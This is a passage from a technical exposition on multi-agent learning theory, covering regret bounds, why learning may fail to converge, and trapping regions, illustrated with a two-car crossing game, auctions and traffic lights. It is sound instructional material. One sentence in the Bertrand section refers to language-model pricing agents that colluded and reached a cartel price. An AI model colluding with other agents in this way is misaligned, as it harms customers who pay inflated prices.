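The schedule that crashes every fifth round relies on learners designed to produce it. Common learning rules have further properties that lower the limit.

Regret matching is one such rule. It plays each action with probability proportional to how much more that action would have earned so far than the agent actually did, and never plays an action that would have earned less. For a class of rules like this in two-agent games, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that strictly dominated actions disappear from long-run play, and that in potential games the frequency of each agent's actions approaches a Nash equilibrium.

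The crossing is a potential game. Its potential is −1 for a crash, 1 for a round in which exactly one car goes, and 0 for a round in which both yield. When one car changes its action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that car's payoff. The frequencies therefore approach one of the three equilibria. If the equilibrium is pure, the share of crashes tends to zero. At the mixed equilibrium, each car goes in a third of rounds, so a + c = 1/3, and since a ≥ 2c, crashes occur in at most 1/9 of rounds. The Viossat and Zapechelnyuk theorem thus lowers the upper limit on the share of crashes from 20% to 11%.

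A similar argument works for mean-based learners, which almost never play an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. Exponential weights and Perturbed Follow the Leader are both mean-based. Under the five-round schedule, always yielding would average 3.6 and always going only 2.8, so a mean-based learner would soon stop going and the schedule would break down. If the frequencies of joint play converge, a car can keep using both actions only if they earn the same on average, which requires the other car to go in exactly a third of rounds. When both cars keep using both actions, the share of crashes therefore tends to 1/9 again. If one car settles on a single action, the other settles on the best reply and the share of crashes tends to zero.

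This argument assumes convergence, which is not guaranteed. It also depends on details of the algorithm. Exponential weights is mean-based with a fixed learning rate chosen to suit the length of the run, but not with a rate that falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number.

Kolumbus and Nisan used the mean-based property to study auctions. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. If the bidders move together through the bids 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, with ties broken at random, neither has regret, and the seller receives less than 0.46 on average. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that two mean-based bidders cannot settle into such a pattern. If their play converges, the winner pays close to the loser's valuation, which here is 1. The seller's revenue can therefore differ by more than a factor of two depending on which no-regret algorithm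 the bidders use, even though the seller takes no part in the learning.

Gradient ascent, the basis of most modern machine learning, needs a different analysis because it is not mean-based. After each round, the agent shifts its action probabilities in the direction that would have raised its payoff fastest, and then makes the smallest correction that turns them back into valid probabilities. The usual theory promises only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, proved that gradient ascent with suitably decreasing steps also leaves no regret against two further kinds of change:

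- The agent replaces every action in some chosen group with a random draw from the actions outside the group.
- The agent arranges some of its actions in a ring and replaces each with one of its two neighbours, chosen by a coin toss.

Joint distributions that pass these tests are semicoarse correlated equilibria. By the paper's definitions, every correlated equilibrium is semicoarse, and every semicoarse equilibrium is coarse. This contradicts one passage in the paper, which calls the semicoarse equilibria a subset of the correlated equilibria.

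The difference appears in a guessing game where one agent picks heads or tails, with no stake in the result, and the other earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong guess or a pass. Suppose heads and tails come up equally often, and the guesser is right in half the rounds and passes in the rest. It earns 1/2 per round, the same as it would earn by always saying heads, so it has no ordinary regret. But if it had replaced every pass with a coin toss, it would have been right in some of those rounds too, so a semicoarse equilibrium contains no passes.

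Ahunbay and Bichler turn such arguments into a general method. To prove that gradient learners avoid an outcome, they maximise its probability subject to the semicoarse inequalities, just as the crash rate was maximised subject to the coarse ones. If the maximum is zero, the share of rounds with that outcome tends to zero.

They applied the method to Bertrand competition. In the earlier market with three sellers and twelve customers, suppose prices move in steps of 1, and all the sellers learn by gradient ascent and see what every price would have earned. The theorem then implies that the lowest price ends up at the sellers' cost of 10 or one step above it, so the customers together pay at most 12 above cost per round, compared with 120 under the cartel. If only two sellers have the lowest cost, the proof needs the stronger condition that profit is strictly concave in price. The result does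 not apply to sellers that anticipate one another's reactions, as the colluding language-model agents did.

The semicoarse inequalities add no further restriction at the crossing, because all three kinds of correlated equilibrium coincide when each agent has two actions. The linear programme gives 1/5 for each of them. The lower figure of 1/9 comes from other properties of the learning rules.

### How fast regret can fall

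The exponential weights bound holds even against an opponent that tries to mislead the learner. Other learners usually change their behaviour gradually, which makes the next round easier to predict. Optimistic algorithms therefore use the last round's payoffs as a prediction of the next round's. In 2015, Syrgkanis and colleagues proved that if all agents use such algorithms, each agent's total regret after n rounds grows no faster than n^(1/4), compared with √n against an arbitrary opponent. Later work reduced this bound to powers of ln n.

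*Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) proved the best general rate from 2025. With m agents and k actions each, an agent's total regret over n rounds is at most a constant times m × (ln k)² × ln n. The algorithm is optimistic exponential weights, except that an agent learns more slowly when it is far ahead of every fixed action. This slowdown prevents some agents from having a lot of regret while others have very negative regret, which was still possible under earlier proofs that the agents' regrets add up to a bounded total.

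*Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) then extended the approach to a broad family of learning rules. Agents can now run different algorithms, as long as each comes from this family. Against arbitrary opponents, an agent's total regret still grows at most in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors, so it loses little if the others use algorithms outside the family.

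An earlier method, Clairvoyant Multiplicative Weights, shows why that fallback is valuable. It achieves bounded total regret over selected rounds, and the agents use all the other rounds to signal to one another through their actions. Soleymani and colleagues point out that the signalling fails if one agent starts a round early or late, and that the method offers no guarantee against an agent that deviates.

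Dividing a bound on total regret by n gives the bound per round. Going from 10,000 to a million rounds cuts the per-round bound by a factor of 10 if the total bound grows as √n, and by a factor of about 67 if it grows as ln n. With the ln n bound, the cars would approach their limiting crash rate sooner, but the limit would still be 1/5.

Regret well below zero would lower the limit on the crash rate. If each car would have earned at least δ less per round by sticking to any fixed action, the limit falls to (1 − 2δ)/5. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) shows that when two agents use certain optimistic algorithms with a small, constant learning rate, one of two things happens. Either their strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium in at least one round, or every fixed action would have done worse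 than their average play by a definite margin. We can't tell in advance from this guarantee which will happen, and the Nash equilibrium could be the mixed one, which has a crash rate of 1/9.

### Testing agents for regret

All these limits depend on the agents' regret, which an operator can often measure. If the operator has a log of everyone's actions and knows the payoffs, it can compute each agent's regret and put it into the crash formula. This works for any agent, including a language model or a person, because the inequalities hold for the record of play however the agents produced it. The resulting limit covers only the logged rounds.

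Regret is harder to measure when payoffs are private, as when only the advertiser knows what a click is worth to it. Hartline describes a method by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos that treats both the value v and the regret r as unknown. Suppose an advertiser won 40% of auctions and paid an average of 0.20 per auction, including those it lost. A higher bid would have won 60% at an average cost of 0.35, so the advertiser's regret is at least 0.2v − 0.15. A lower bid would have won 20% at an average cost of 0.04, so its regret is at least 0.16 − 0.2v. The smallest regret that satisfies both conditions is 0.005, at v = 0.775. At any other value the minimum regret is higher, so an analyst can use the data to establish that an agent has regret, but not that it has none. Kolumbus and Nisan cite studies of large advertising data sets in which the bids were largely consistent with no-regret learning.

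For language models, the best-known test is *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) by Park and colleagues, who had models make repeated decisions and play repeated games against one another. The models often behaved like no-regret learners, but even GPT-4, one of the strongest at the time, failed on some simple sequences of payoffs. Park and colleagues then proposed a training objective that penalises regret directly, which improved performance on those sequences. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results are not a reliable guide to current models. To use the crash limit for a newer model, an operator would have to measure that model's regret in the game and against the agents it will face.

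## Why learning may never settle

Agents can have vanishing regret and still change their strategies forever. An operator then knows something about their average play but cannot predict what they will do next week. Learning settles in some kinds of games, but theorems show that no learning rule of certain broad types settles in every game.

### Averages that converge while play does not

In matching pennies, agents A and B each show heads or tails. A earns 1 if the coins match, and B earns 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent shows heads with probability 1/2.

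Suppose both agents use exponential weights with a learning rate so small that luck evens out before their strategies change noticeably. A starts by showing heads 80% of the time and B 50%. B wins more often with tails, so its probability of heads falls. Once B mostly shows tails, A's probability of heads falls too, and B then has reason to return to heads. The pair of probabilities moves from (80%, 50%) to (50%, 20%), (20%, 50%), (50%, 80%) and back to the start. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), where x and y are the two probabilities of heads, stays at 0.04 throughout. At the equilibrium it would be 0.0625, so the agents never get there.

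The players' average frequencies of heads do settle. The rule changes the logarithm of A's odds of showing heads in proportion to 2y − 1, the advantage of heads over tails. After a full cycle A's odds are back where they began, so 2y − 1 must have averaged zero, and B must have shown heads half the time. The same argument applied to B's odds shows that A also showed heads half the time.

This matters when someone stops training and uses the result. If A stops at 80% heads, an opponent who notices can win 80% of rounds. If A instead plays its average over a lap, no opponent can win more than half.

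With larger steps, the agents spiral outward instead of returning to the same loop, because each step follows a straight line tangent to the loop and ends slightly outside it. With η = 0.1, a lap close to the equilibrium takes about 130 rounds, and each lap is about a sixth wider than the last. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results of this kind, in which averages converge although play diverges, cycles or is chaotic.

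The averages behave well here because matching pennies is in effect a zero-sum game. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff makes each agent's gain exactly the other's loss. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) gives a short proof for all two-agent games of this type. The proof takes a record of play that is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium and considers agents who instead draw their actions independently, with the same frequencies as in the record.

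1. An agent's payoff from any fixed action depends only on the other agent's frequencies, so it is the same in both cases.
2. Moving to independent draws therefore cannot gain either agent more than ε. Since one agent's gain is the other's loss, it cannot cost either agent more than ε.
3. The best fixed action earns at most ε more than the record, and hence at most 2ε more than independent play.

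The frequencies thus form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than 2ε by changing only its own strategy. If both agents in matching pennies meet the exponential weights bound after 10,000 rounds, 2ε is about 0.033.

The restriction to two agents is essential because any two-agent game becomes a three-agent zero-sum game if we add a passive agent whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two's. A theorem for three-agent zero-sum games would therefore cover every two-agent game. In two-agent zero-sum games, some other algorithms, including optimistic ones, make the strategies themselves converge.

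### Shapley's game

Outside zero-sum games, the averages may not settle either. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964. In a standard version, two agents, A and B, each pick red, green or blue. A earns 1 if it picks the same colour as B. B earns 1 if it picks the colour that follows A's, in the order red, green, blue and then red again. All other payoffs are 0. At the only equilibrium, both agents pick each colour a third of the time and earn an average of 1/3 per round.

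Suppose both agents use Follow the Leader, which in a game means that each plays the best reply to how often the other has made each choice. If both begin with red, B soon switches to green. A stays with red until B has picked green more often than red, then switches to green too. B stays with green until A has picked green more often than red, then switches to blue. The agents continue this way, cycling through six of the nine joint choices.

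Because the agents react to the whole history, each stage has to outweigh everything before it and lasts about 1.47 times as long as the previous one. The share of rounds in which A has picked red therefore swings forever between about 13% and 59%. This makes the agents hard to predict, but neither has any regret in the long run, and each averages at least 0.41 per round, more than it would earn at the equilibrium.

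### Chaos

The next stage of Shapley's cycle can be predicted from the earlier ones, but learning can also be chaotic, meaning that paths from almost identical starting points separate exponentially fast. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) found chaos in rock-paper-scissors between two agents that use reinforcement learning to adjust how often they play each move. Even in the zero-sum case, the path could be simple or complex depending on where the agents started.

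*Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) describes a variant of the game in which ties slightly favour one of the agents. The strategies cycle round the mixed equilibrium in the ordinary game, but some paths are chaotic in the variant. How far ahead one can predict a chaotic path is measured by its Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

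According to *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, both agents still earn their optimal values on average over time despite this chaos, and their strategies keep returning almost exactly to earlier positions. Chaos can be harmful when agents have similar interests and learn in steps of fixed size, because they may keep misusing a shared resource, as can happen in routing.

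Smooth learning at the crossing cannot be chaotic. Two probabilities describe the cars' strategies, so their path lies in a plane, where paths cannot cross and must approach a resting point, a cycle or a combination of the two. But learning can become chaotic in larger games. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) simulated two agents with 50 actions each and randomly chosen payoffs. Play settled, cycled or became chaotic depending on the learning parameters, and it did not settle over a large part of their range. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) showed that in random games with many actions, the range of parameters for which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of agents grows. Payoffs in real systems are not random, however, and a structure such as that of a potential game can restore convergence.

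### Agents that do not know one another's payoffs

Perhaps a cleverer learning rule would always reach a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ruled this out for a large class of rules. They assume the following:

- Strategies change smoothly in continuous time, without randomness.
- The change depends only on the current profile, not on the date or on earlier play.
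- The rule is uncoupled. An agent may use everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not the other agents' payoff functions.

Hart and Mas-Colell consider families of games that each have exactly one Nash equilibrium. A rule succeeds on a family if, in every game, it reaches the equilibrium from every starting point and small displacements from the equilibrium die out exponentially. They give examples of games and show that no uncoupled rule succeeds on any family that includes every game with payoffs close to those of one example. They do not assume that agents pursue their own interests, so rules that make agents altruistic or irrational fail too.

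One of their proofs uses a game with three agents, each with two actions. Agent 1 earns 1 if its action differs from agent 2's, agent 2 earns 1 if its action differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 earns 1 if its action differs from agent 1's. At the only equilibrium, every agent chooses each action half the time.

Suppose agent 1 alone moves to 51%. A slight change to agent 3's payoffs would make agent 3 indifferent between its actions when agent 1 plays 51%, and the equilibrium of this altered game would be (51%, 50%, 50%). A successful rule must keep agent 1 at 51% in the altered game. But agent 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and it cannot use agent 3's payoffs, so it must also stay at 51% in the original game. By the same reasoning, neither of the other agents moves back if it alone is displaced.

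A 3 × 3 matrix describes how small displacements evolve, and by this argument its diagonal entries are all zero. Its eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, because the eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries. For displacements to die out exponentially, every eigenvalue must have a negative real part, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

A rule that uses everyone's payoffs can easily succeed on these families by computing the equilibrium and moving straight towards it. Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that some coordination must come from either the type of equilibrium or the learning rule.

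### Settling by random search

Learning can settle in some games if agents sometimes choose at random. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) considers agents that see everyone's past actions but know only their own payoffs. In two-agent games that have a pure equilibrium and in which each agent always has a single best reply, the paper's simplest rule leads the agents to a pure equilibrium. Under this rule, an agent repeats its last action if that was the best reply to the other's last action, and otherwise picks an action at random.

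The crossing meets these conditions. After a crash or a round in which both cars yield, both pick at random. With probability 1/2, exactly one car then goes, and the pair has settled because neither car changes its choice again. They crash with probability 1/4 and both yield with probability 1/4. If the first round is also random, two-thirds of pairs settle without a crash, and the average is half a crash per pair.

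Other games with pure equilibria need two rounds of memory. An agent repeats its action only if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. The agents always reach a pure equilibrium eventually, but slowly. The cars would crash 2.5 times on average, and ten agents with two actions each and a single pure equilibrium would need around a million rounds to find it. If the only equilibria are mixed, agents with longer memories can come close to one.

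The method works because agents will try any action, including ones that look bad. Hart and Mas-Colell note that even forbidding agents to play their currently worst action would prevent convergence in the three-agent game above. Such random search is a poor way for real cars to learn, though it may suit a simulator.

### A loop of equilibria

The 2003 theorem leaves open whether agents that know one another's payoffs could always settle without randomness. Milionis and colleagues proved a negative result that applies whether or not the rule is uncoupled. They assume that the current profile alone determines how the profile changes, that it changes continuously, and that every Nash equilibrium is a resting point. The result holds whether time runs continuously or in rounds.

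Their strict definition of convergence requires a continuous function, which we can picture as height, that falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They use a game in which two agents have three actions each and the equilibria form a closed loop of six straight segments in the space of profiles.

The proof uses the Conley index, a tool from topology, but its idea can be explained without it. Suppose such a height function exists. The loop lies at the lowest level, and the profiles just above that level form a thin tube around it, which every path eventually enters. The whole space of profiles has no holes, so we can shrink the loop to a point within that space. Now let every stage of the shrinking evolve under the learning rule until all of it lies inside the tube. The original loop stays where it is, because it consists of equilibria,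 which the learning rule does not move. We would then have a way to shrink the loop to a point inside the tube, which is impossible for the same reason that a string running all the way round the inside of a hollow ring cannot be shrunk to a point without leaving the ring.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's informal summary, according to which play must fail to reach the equilibria from some starting points. Milionis et al. discuss a counterexample to this summary that colleagues raised. Imagine a disc whose edge is the loop of equilibria, where every point inside moves straight up until it reaches the edge. Every path ends at an equilibrium, but no suitable height function exists, because a path runs from the bottom of the edge to the top and the function must give both points the same height. This kind of convergence is fragile, because tiny disturbances could push the agents along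 the edge from the top back to the bottom and then into the disc again, and this cycle could repeat for ever.

The theorem also depends on a degenerate game, in which equilibria form a continuum. In a nondegenerate game, such as the crossing, equilibria are isolated. Milionis and colleagues show that a convergent rule then exists, but it requires finding one equilibrium in advance. The agents move straight towards that equilibrium at a speed proportional to their total possible gain from changing their strategies.

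Aiming only for an approximate equilibrium does not always avoid the problem. For a range of games around their example, including nondegenerate ones, no rule converges to the set of ε-Nash equilibria if every such equilibrium must be a resting point of the rule. Calculations in the 2022 version suggest that this holds for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The theorem does not cover random rules, and how far it applies to agents with memory is partly open.

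### Equilibria that are hard to compute

Finding a Nash equilibrium can be hard even for a central computer that knows every payoff. For two agents, the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, so an efficient algorithm for it would lead to efficient algorithms for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The hardness of computing an equilibrium also limits learning. If agents needed little computation per round and always reached an equilibrium within a reasonable number of rounds, simulating them would be an efficient way to compute one. Hardness therefore limits how quickly agents can settle in the worst case, but it does not stop them from settling eventually. Milionis and colleagues stress that their theorem does not follow from hardness, since simple rules can converge to points that are extremely hard to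 compute. Some games are also easy to solve, such as the crossing, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Where learning does settle

In a potential game such as the crossing, learning tends to push the potential up. Adding 1 to the potential given earlier leaves all its differences unchanged and gives:

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0 | 2 |
| A yields | 2 | 1 |

If B yields after a crash while A still goes, B's payoff rises from 0 to 2, and so does the potential. If A then yields too, A's payoff falls from 7 to 6, and the potential falls from 2 to 1.

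When A goes with probability p and B with probability q, the expected potential is 1 + p + q − 3pq. Under exponential weights with small steps, the expected potential rises until the strategies stop changing, so the cars cannot cycle. It equals 2 when one car always goes and the other always yields, and 4/3 at the mixed equilibrium. The cars approach the mixed equilibrium only if p and q start out exactly equal. Otherwise, the car that starts out more likely to go ends up always going, and the other ends up always yielding.

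The cars can crash many times before that. Suppose A starts by going 50% of the time and B 40%. With η = 0.0083, the rate used earlier for 10,000 rounds, they crash about 370 times before B has almost stopped going. With η = 0.1, they crash about 30 times.

Two copies of one program with the same starting weights have p = q, so only chance differences in their random draws can separate them. At the lower learning rate, separation typically takes thousands of rounds and several hundred crashes. Copies that do not randomise may never separate. Under Follow the Leader, each car goes when the other has gone in less than a third of past rounds. If both cars use this rule and start with Go, they always make the same choice. Each car's average approaches the mixed equilibrium, which has a crash rate of 1/9, but the cars crash in a third of all rounds.

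A local guarantee holds in many more games. An equilibrium is strict if every agent would lose by switching to any other action. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, report that the strict equilibria are exactly the points that are stable and attract nearby play under follow-the-regularized-leader. This is a family of no-regret rules that includes exponential weights. Matching pennies, Shapley's game and the three-agent game have no strict equilibrium, so these learners have no point to settle on. It may still be possible to prove that their play stays within some set of profiles.

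Both crash-free equilibria of the crossing are strict. A designer can therefore choose which car will go first, and reduce the number of crashes, by starting the cars' strategies near one of these equilibria. If B starts by going 10% of the time instead of 40%, the expected number of crashes at the lower learning rate falls from about 370 to about 60.

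## Sets of joint strategies that learning never leaves

Even if learning never settles, we may be able to prove that the agents' strategies stay within safe bounds. For example, traffic lights that never stop adjusting their timings are acceptable as long as every direction keeps getting some green time. The proof can rely on the learning rules or, in some games, only on how each agent ranks the outcomes.

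### Trapping regions

Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, adapt a tool from the study of dynamical systems. They write the strategies of all the agents as one list of N numbers, x, such as the probability with which each car goes. In each round, learning changes the list according to

x(t + 1) = x(t) + γF(x(t)),

where F is the direction in which the agents' algorithms move these numbers and γ is the step size. Each agent may use a different algorithm, but its next move must depend only on the current joint strategy.

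A trapping region is a closed, bounded set T such that x + γF(x) lies in the interior of T for every x in T. Learning that starts in T therefore never leaves it. If T is also convex, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem ensures that it contains a resting point, where F is zero. The agents need not reach that point, and it need not be a Nash equilibrium.

If the steps are small enough, we only have to check that points on the boundary of T move inward. A path cannot get from deep inside T to the outside in one small step, so it must come close to the boundary before it leaves. Since F is continuous, points close to the boundary move inward if the boundary points do.

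The test is simplest for a box, in which each number x(k) has its own lowest and highest value. Two inequalities must hold for every k:

- F(k) > 0 wherever x(k) is at its lowest value in the box.
- F(k) < 0 wherever x(k) is at its highest value in the box.

Let m be the weakest inward push on any face and M the largest component of F anywhere in the box, both in absolute value. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that F differs between any two points by at most L times the distance between them. The box is a trapping region if the step size γ is less than m/(LM). Within a distance m/L of a face, the push is still inward. A point further away cannot reach the face in one step, because it moves towards it by at most γM, which is less than m/L.

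Each inequality involves only one agent's learning rule. A manufacturer could therefore prove that its own cars stay within their range as long as all other cars stay within theirs. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could use such checks to approve algorithms before deployment. But if one participant leaves its range, as a human driver might, the proofs for all the others no longer apply.

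### An example to check by hand

Suppose agent 1 chooses a number ψ and agent 2 a number θ. They use gradient descent to reduce their losses, ψ⁴ + εψθ for agent 1 and θ⁴ − εψθ for agent 2, where ε is a small positive number. The directions of learning are

F(1) = −4ψ³ − εθ and F(2) = −4θ³ + εψ.

The only resting point is (0, 0), which is also the only Nash equilibrium. Very close to it, the cubic terms are negligible, so one step takes (ψ, θ) to (ψ − γεθ, θ + γεψ). This multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + γ²ε², so learning moves away from it even when the step is small. The paper's proof gives the factor as 1 + γε, but the terms in γε cancel. With continuous learning, the distance would shrink instead.

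The square in which ψ and θ both lie between −√ε and √ε is a trapping region for small enough steps. On its right side, ψ = √ε and F(1) = −4ε√ε − εθ. The inward push is weakest at θ = −√ε, where F(1) = −3ε√ε, so F(1) is negative along the whole side. The same argument applies to the other three sides.

Here m = 3ε√ε, M = 5ε√ε and L can be 13ε, so any step below 3/(65ε) is safe. For ε = 0.01 this limit is 4.6. Czechowski and Oliehoek report a limit of 0.0046 for the same square, which is safe but lower than necessary. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, learning ends up circling the equilibrium at a distance of about 0.004, although the square extends to 0.1 in each direction. A trapping region can therefore be far larger than the area where learning ends up.

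The same algebra shows that a square of half-width s meets the definition only if s is greater than √ε/2. For ε = 0.04 this bound is exactly 0.1, so a square of half-width 0.1 fails because F(1) is zero at one corner. Czechowski and Oliehoek's program accepted that square, with a step limit of 10⁻¹⁷. The tiny limit looks like a rounding error, which a rigorous program would have to control.

### Checking larger systems

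That program implements the first of two algorithms. It needs a formula for F and a Lipschitz constant L, and it treats each face of the box as follows:

1. Evaluate F at the centre of the face. If the push there is zero or outward, the box is not a trapping region.
2. If the inward push at the centre exceeds L times half the diameter of the face, the push is inward on the whole face.
3. Otherwise, cut the face in half across its longest side and repeat the test on each half.

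For the right side of the square with ε = 0.01, the push at the centre is 0.004, but L times half the diameter is 0.013, so the first test is inconclusive. Three rounds of halving give a conclusive result. The algorithm always finishes if the inequalities hold, but it may keep halving forever if the push falls to zero at a single point.

The second algorithm is for cases where F comes from a simulator. It evaluates F at evenly spaced points on each face and accepts the box if the push is inward at all of them. These samples alone don't prove that the push is inward at the points in between, but they do if L is less than m*/D, where m* is the weakest push at any sampled point and D is the greatest distance from a point on a face to its nearest sample.

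Czechowski and Oliehoek used sampling on a simulated network of four crossings, each 200 metres from its two nearest neighbours. The lights at each crossing serve north–south and east–west traffic in turn within a 60-second cycle. Each controller learns how many seconds to give north–south traffic in order to reduce the time vehicles spend on the roads leading to its crossing. The proposed region, [20, 40]⁴, gives each direction at least 20 seconds of green per cycle. Each face of this box has three dimensions, and they sampled five values along each, which gives 125 samples per face and 1,000 across the eight faces. The push was inward at every sample.

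The check took about half an hour on 32 processors, while simulating 500 steps of learning took about eight hours for each starting point. The check used about 16 processor-hours and the four simulated paths used about 32, so the check finished sooner mainly because its samples could run in parallel.

Czechowski and Oliehoek conclude that learning never leaves the region, but their samples do not prove this. Without a formula for the rewards, they had no Lipschitz constant to bound how much the push could change between samples. If the outermost samples lie on the edges of each face, a point on the face can be 4.3 seconds from the nearest sample, and the push might turn outward there. The four simulated paths started on the boundary and stayed inside, which makes the conclusion more plausible. Even a proof would guarantee only that no direction faces a permanent red light, and the queues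 might still not clear.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of agents. With one number per agent and five values per dimension, N agents need 2N × 5^(N−1) samples. Ten crossings would need 39 million, or about 70 processor-years at the same processing time per sample. The method is far from feasible for a neural network with millions of adjustable weights, although it might work for a pre-trained network that retrains only a small last layer.

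### A region for the crossing game

At the crossing, the check takes two lines of algebra. Let car A go with probability p and car B with probability q, and consider the region where p is at least 0.9 and q at most 0.1. Going earns A 1 − 3q more than yielding, which is at least 0.7 in this region. Going earns B 1 − 3p more than yielding, which is at most −1.7. Exponential weights therefore raises p and lowers q in every round, whatever the learning rate, and the pair never leaves the region. (If p reaches 1 or q reaches 0, it simply stays there.)

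The chance of a crash is pq, so it is at most 10% in every round. Vanishing regret guaranteed only that its long-run average is at most 20%. The same argument works whenever p starts above 1/3 and q below 1/3, and the chance of a crash then never exceeds q's starting value. For example, if B starts by going 1% of the time, the chance of a crash is never more than 1%.

This argument assumes that each car learns from expected payoffs, which depend on the other car's probabilities. Suppose instead that each car sees only the other's actual move. If A goes with probability exactly 90% and B happens to go, A's probability falls below 90%.

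Starting slightly inside the region restores the guarantee with high probability. Exponential weights divides every payoff by the highest one, here 7, so the logarithm of A's odds of going rises by one unit of ln(1 + η)/7 when B yields and falls by two units when B goes. B goes in at most 10% of rounds while the cars are in the region, so the chance that this logarithm ever falls D units below its starting value is at most 2.54^(−D). With η = 0.0083, a unit is about 0.00118. If A starts with a 90.2% chance of going and B with a 9.8% chance, the logarithm of each car's odds is 0.0224, or about 19 units, inside its limit, and the chance that either car ever leaves the region is below one in ten million. But with η = 1, a unit is about 0.1, and one round in which B goes would take A from 90.2% to 88.3%.

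A region is useful only if learning never leaves it and every profile in it is acceptable. Every profile with a crash chance of at most 1% is acceptable, but learning can leave the set of these profiles. For example, when each car goes 10% of the time, the crash chance is exactly 1%, and both cars learn to go more often, which pushes it above 1%. Learning can't leave the set of all profiles, but that set includes the unacceptable profile where both cars always go and are certain to crash.

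One box also cannot cover both crash-free equilibria, because it would have to allow A to go with probability 1 and B to go with probability 1, and would therefore contain the profile in which both go. The designer has to decide which car has priority. A trapping region limits probabilities, not positions, so cars whose strategies stay inside it can still crash, unlike cars whose controls keep them within a safe set of physical states.

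### Guarantees from preferences alone

We can sometimes find such regions from which outcomes each agent prefers, without knowing the payoffs. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys a way to draw these preferences as a graph. Each point is a joint action, and an arrow connects any two that differ in only one agent's action, pointing to the one that agent prefers.

At the crossing, two arrows leave (Go, Go), because either car would gain by yielding, and two leave (Yield, Yield), because either would gain by going. All four end at (Go, Yield) or (Yield, Go), which no arrows leave. The graph is the same whether each car's penalty for a crash is small or large.

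A set of joint actions is closed under better replies if no arrow leads out of it. A sink equilibrium is a closed set that contains no smaller closed set, so the agents can get from any joint action in it to any other by following arrows. Every game has at least one sink equilibrium. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single member, so the crossing has two sink equilibria. In versions of Shapley's game without ties, the six joint actions through which play cycles form a sink equilibrium.

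Abbadi and colleagues study follow-the-regularized-leader in continuous time, with agents that learn from expected payoffs. Suppose we select some of each agent's actions, and the resulting set of joint actions is closed under better replies. They prove that agents that start close enough to using only these actions stay close, and that the probability of every other action tends to zero. If there are no ties, the converse also holds, so the preference graph alone determines whether a set formed this way is stable.

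The proof uses the fact that, near the restricted set, each excluded action earns less than some permitted action by at least a fixed margin. The excluded action's total score therefore keeps falling further behind.

Agents can stay within a set of joint strategies without settling on one of them. Suppose two agents play matching pennies but can also choose to stop. Both earn 5 if both stop, while an agent that stops alone earns −1 and the other earns 0. The four joint actions without stopping form a closed set. As long as each agent stops with probability below 1/6, stopping earns less than 0 on average, and showing at least one side of the coin earns 0 or more. The probability of stopping therefore falls towards zero while the agents keep cycling between heads and tails. This guarantee is only local, since agents that start by stopping most of the time learn to always stop.

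The graph can also rule out trapping regions. For the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of exponential weights, every trapping region contains an attractor, a set that draws in all nearby play and keeps it. Abbadi and colleagues prove that if the agents can get from every joint action to every other by following the graph's arrows, the only attractor is the whole space of profiles, so no smaller trapping region exists. Ordinary matching pennies is such a game. Continuous learning there moves in closed loops and never leaves the region inside a loop, but nothing pushes play back inward, and learning in finite steps spirals out.

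### Where the size of payoffs matters

In 2019, Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested that sink equilibria might identify the attractors of the replicator dynamic in general. Later work turned this into a conjecture that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved the conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025).

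Their counterexample for three agents contains a smaller game in which each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each agent earns 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and otherwise earns nothing. Starting from (0, 0, 0), any agent gains by switching to 1, but after that nobody gains by switching, so no series of single improvements leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

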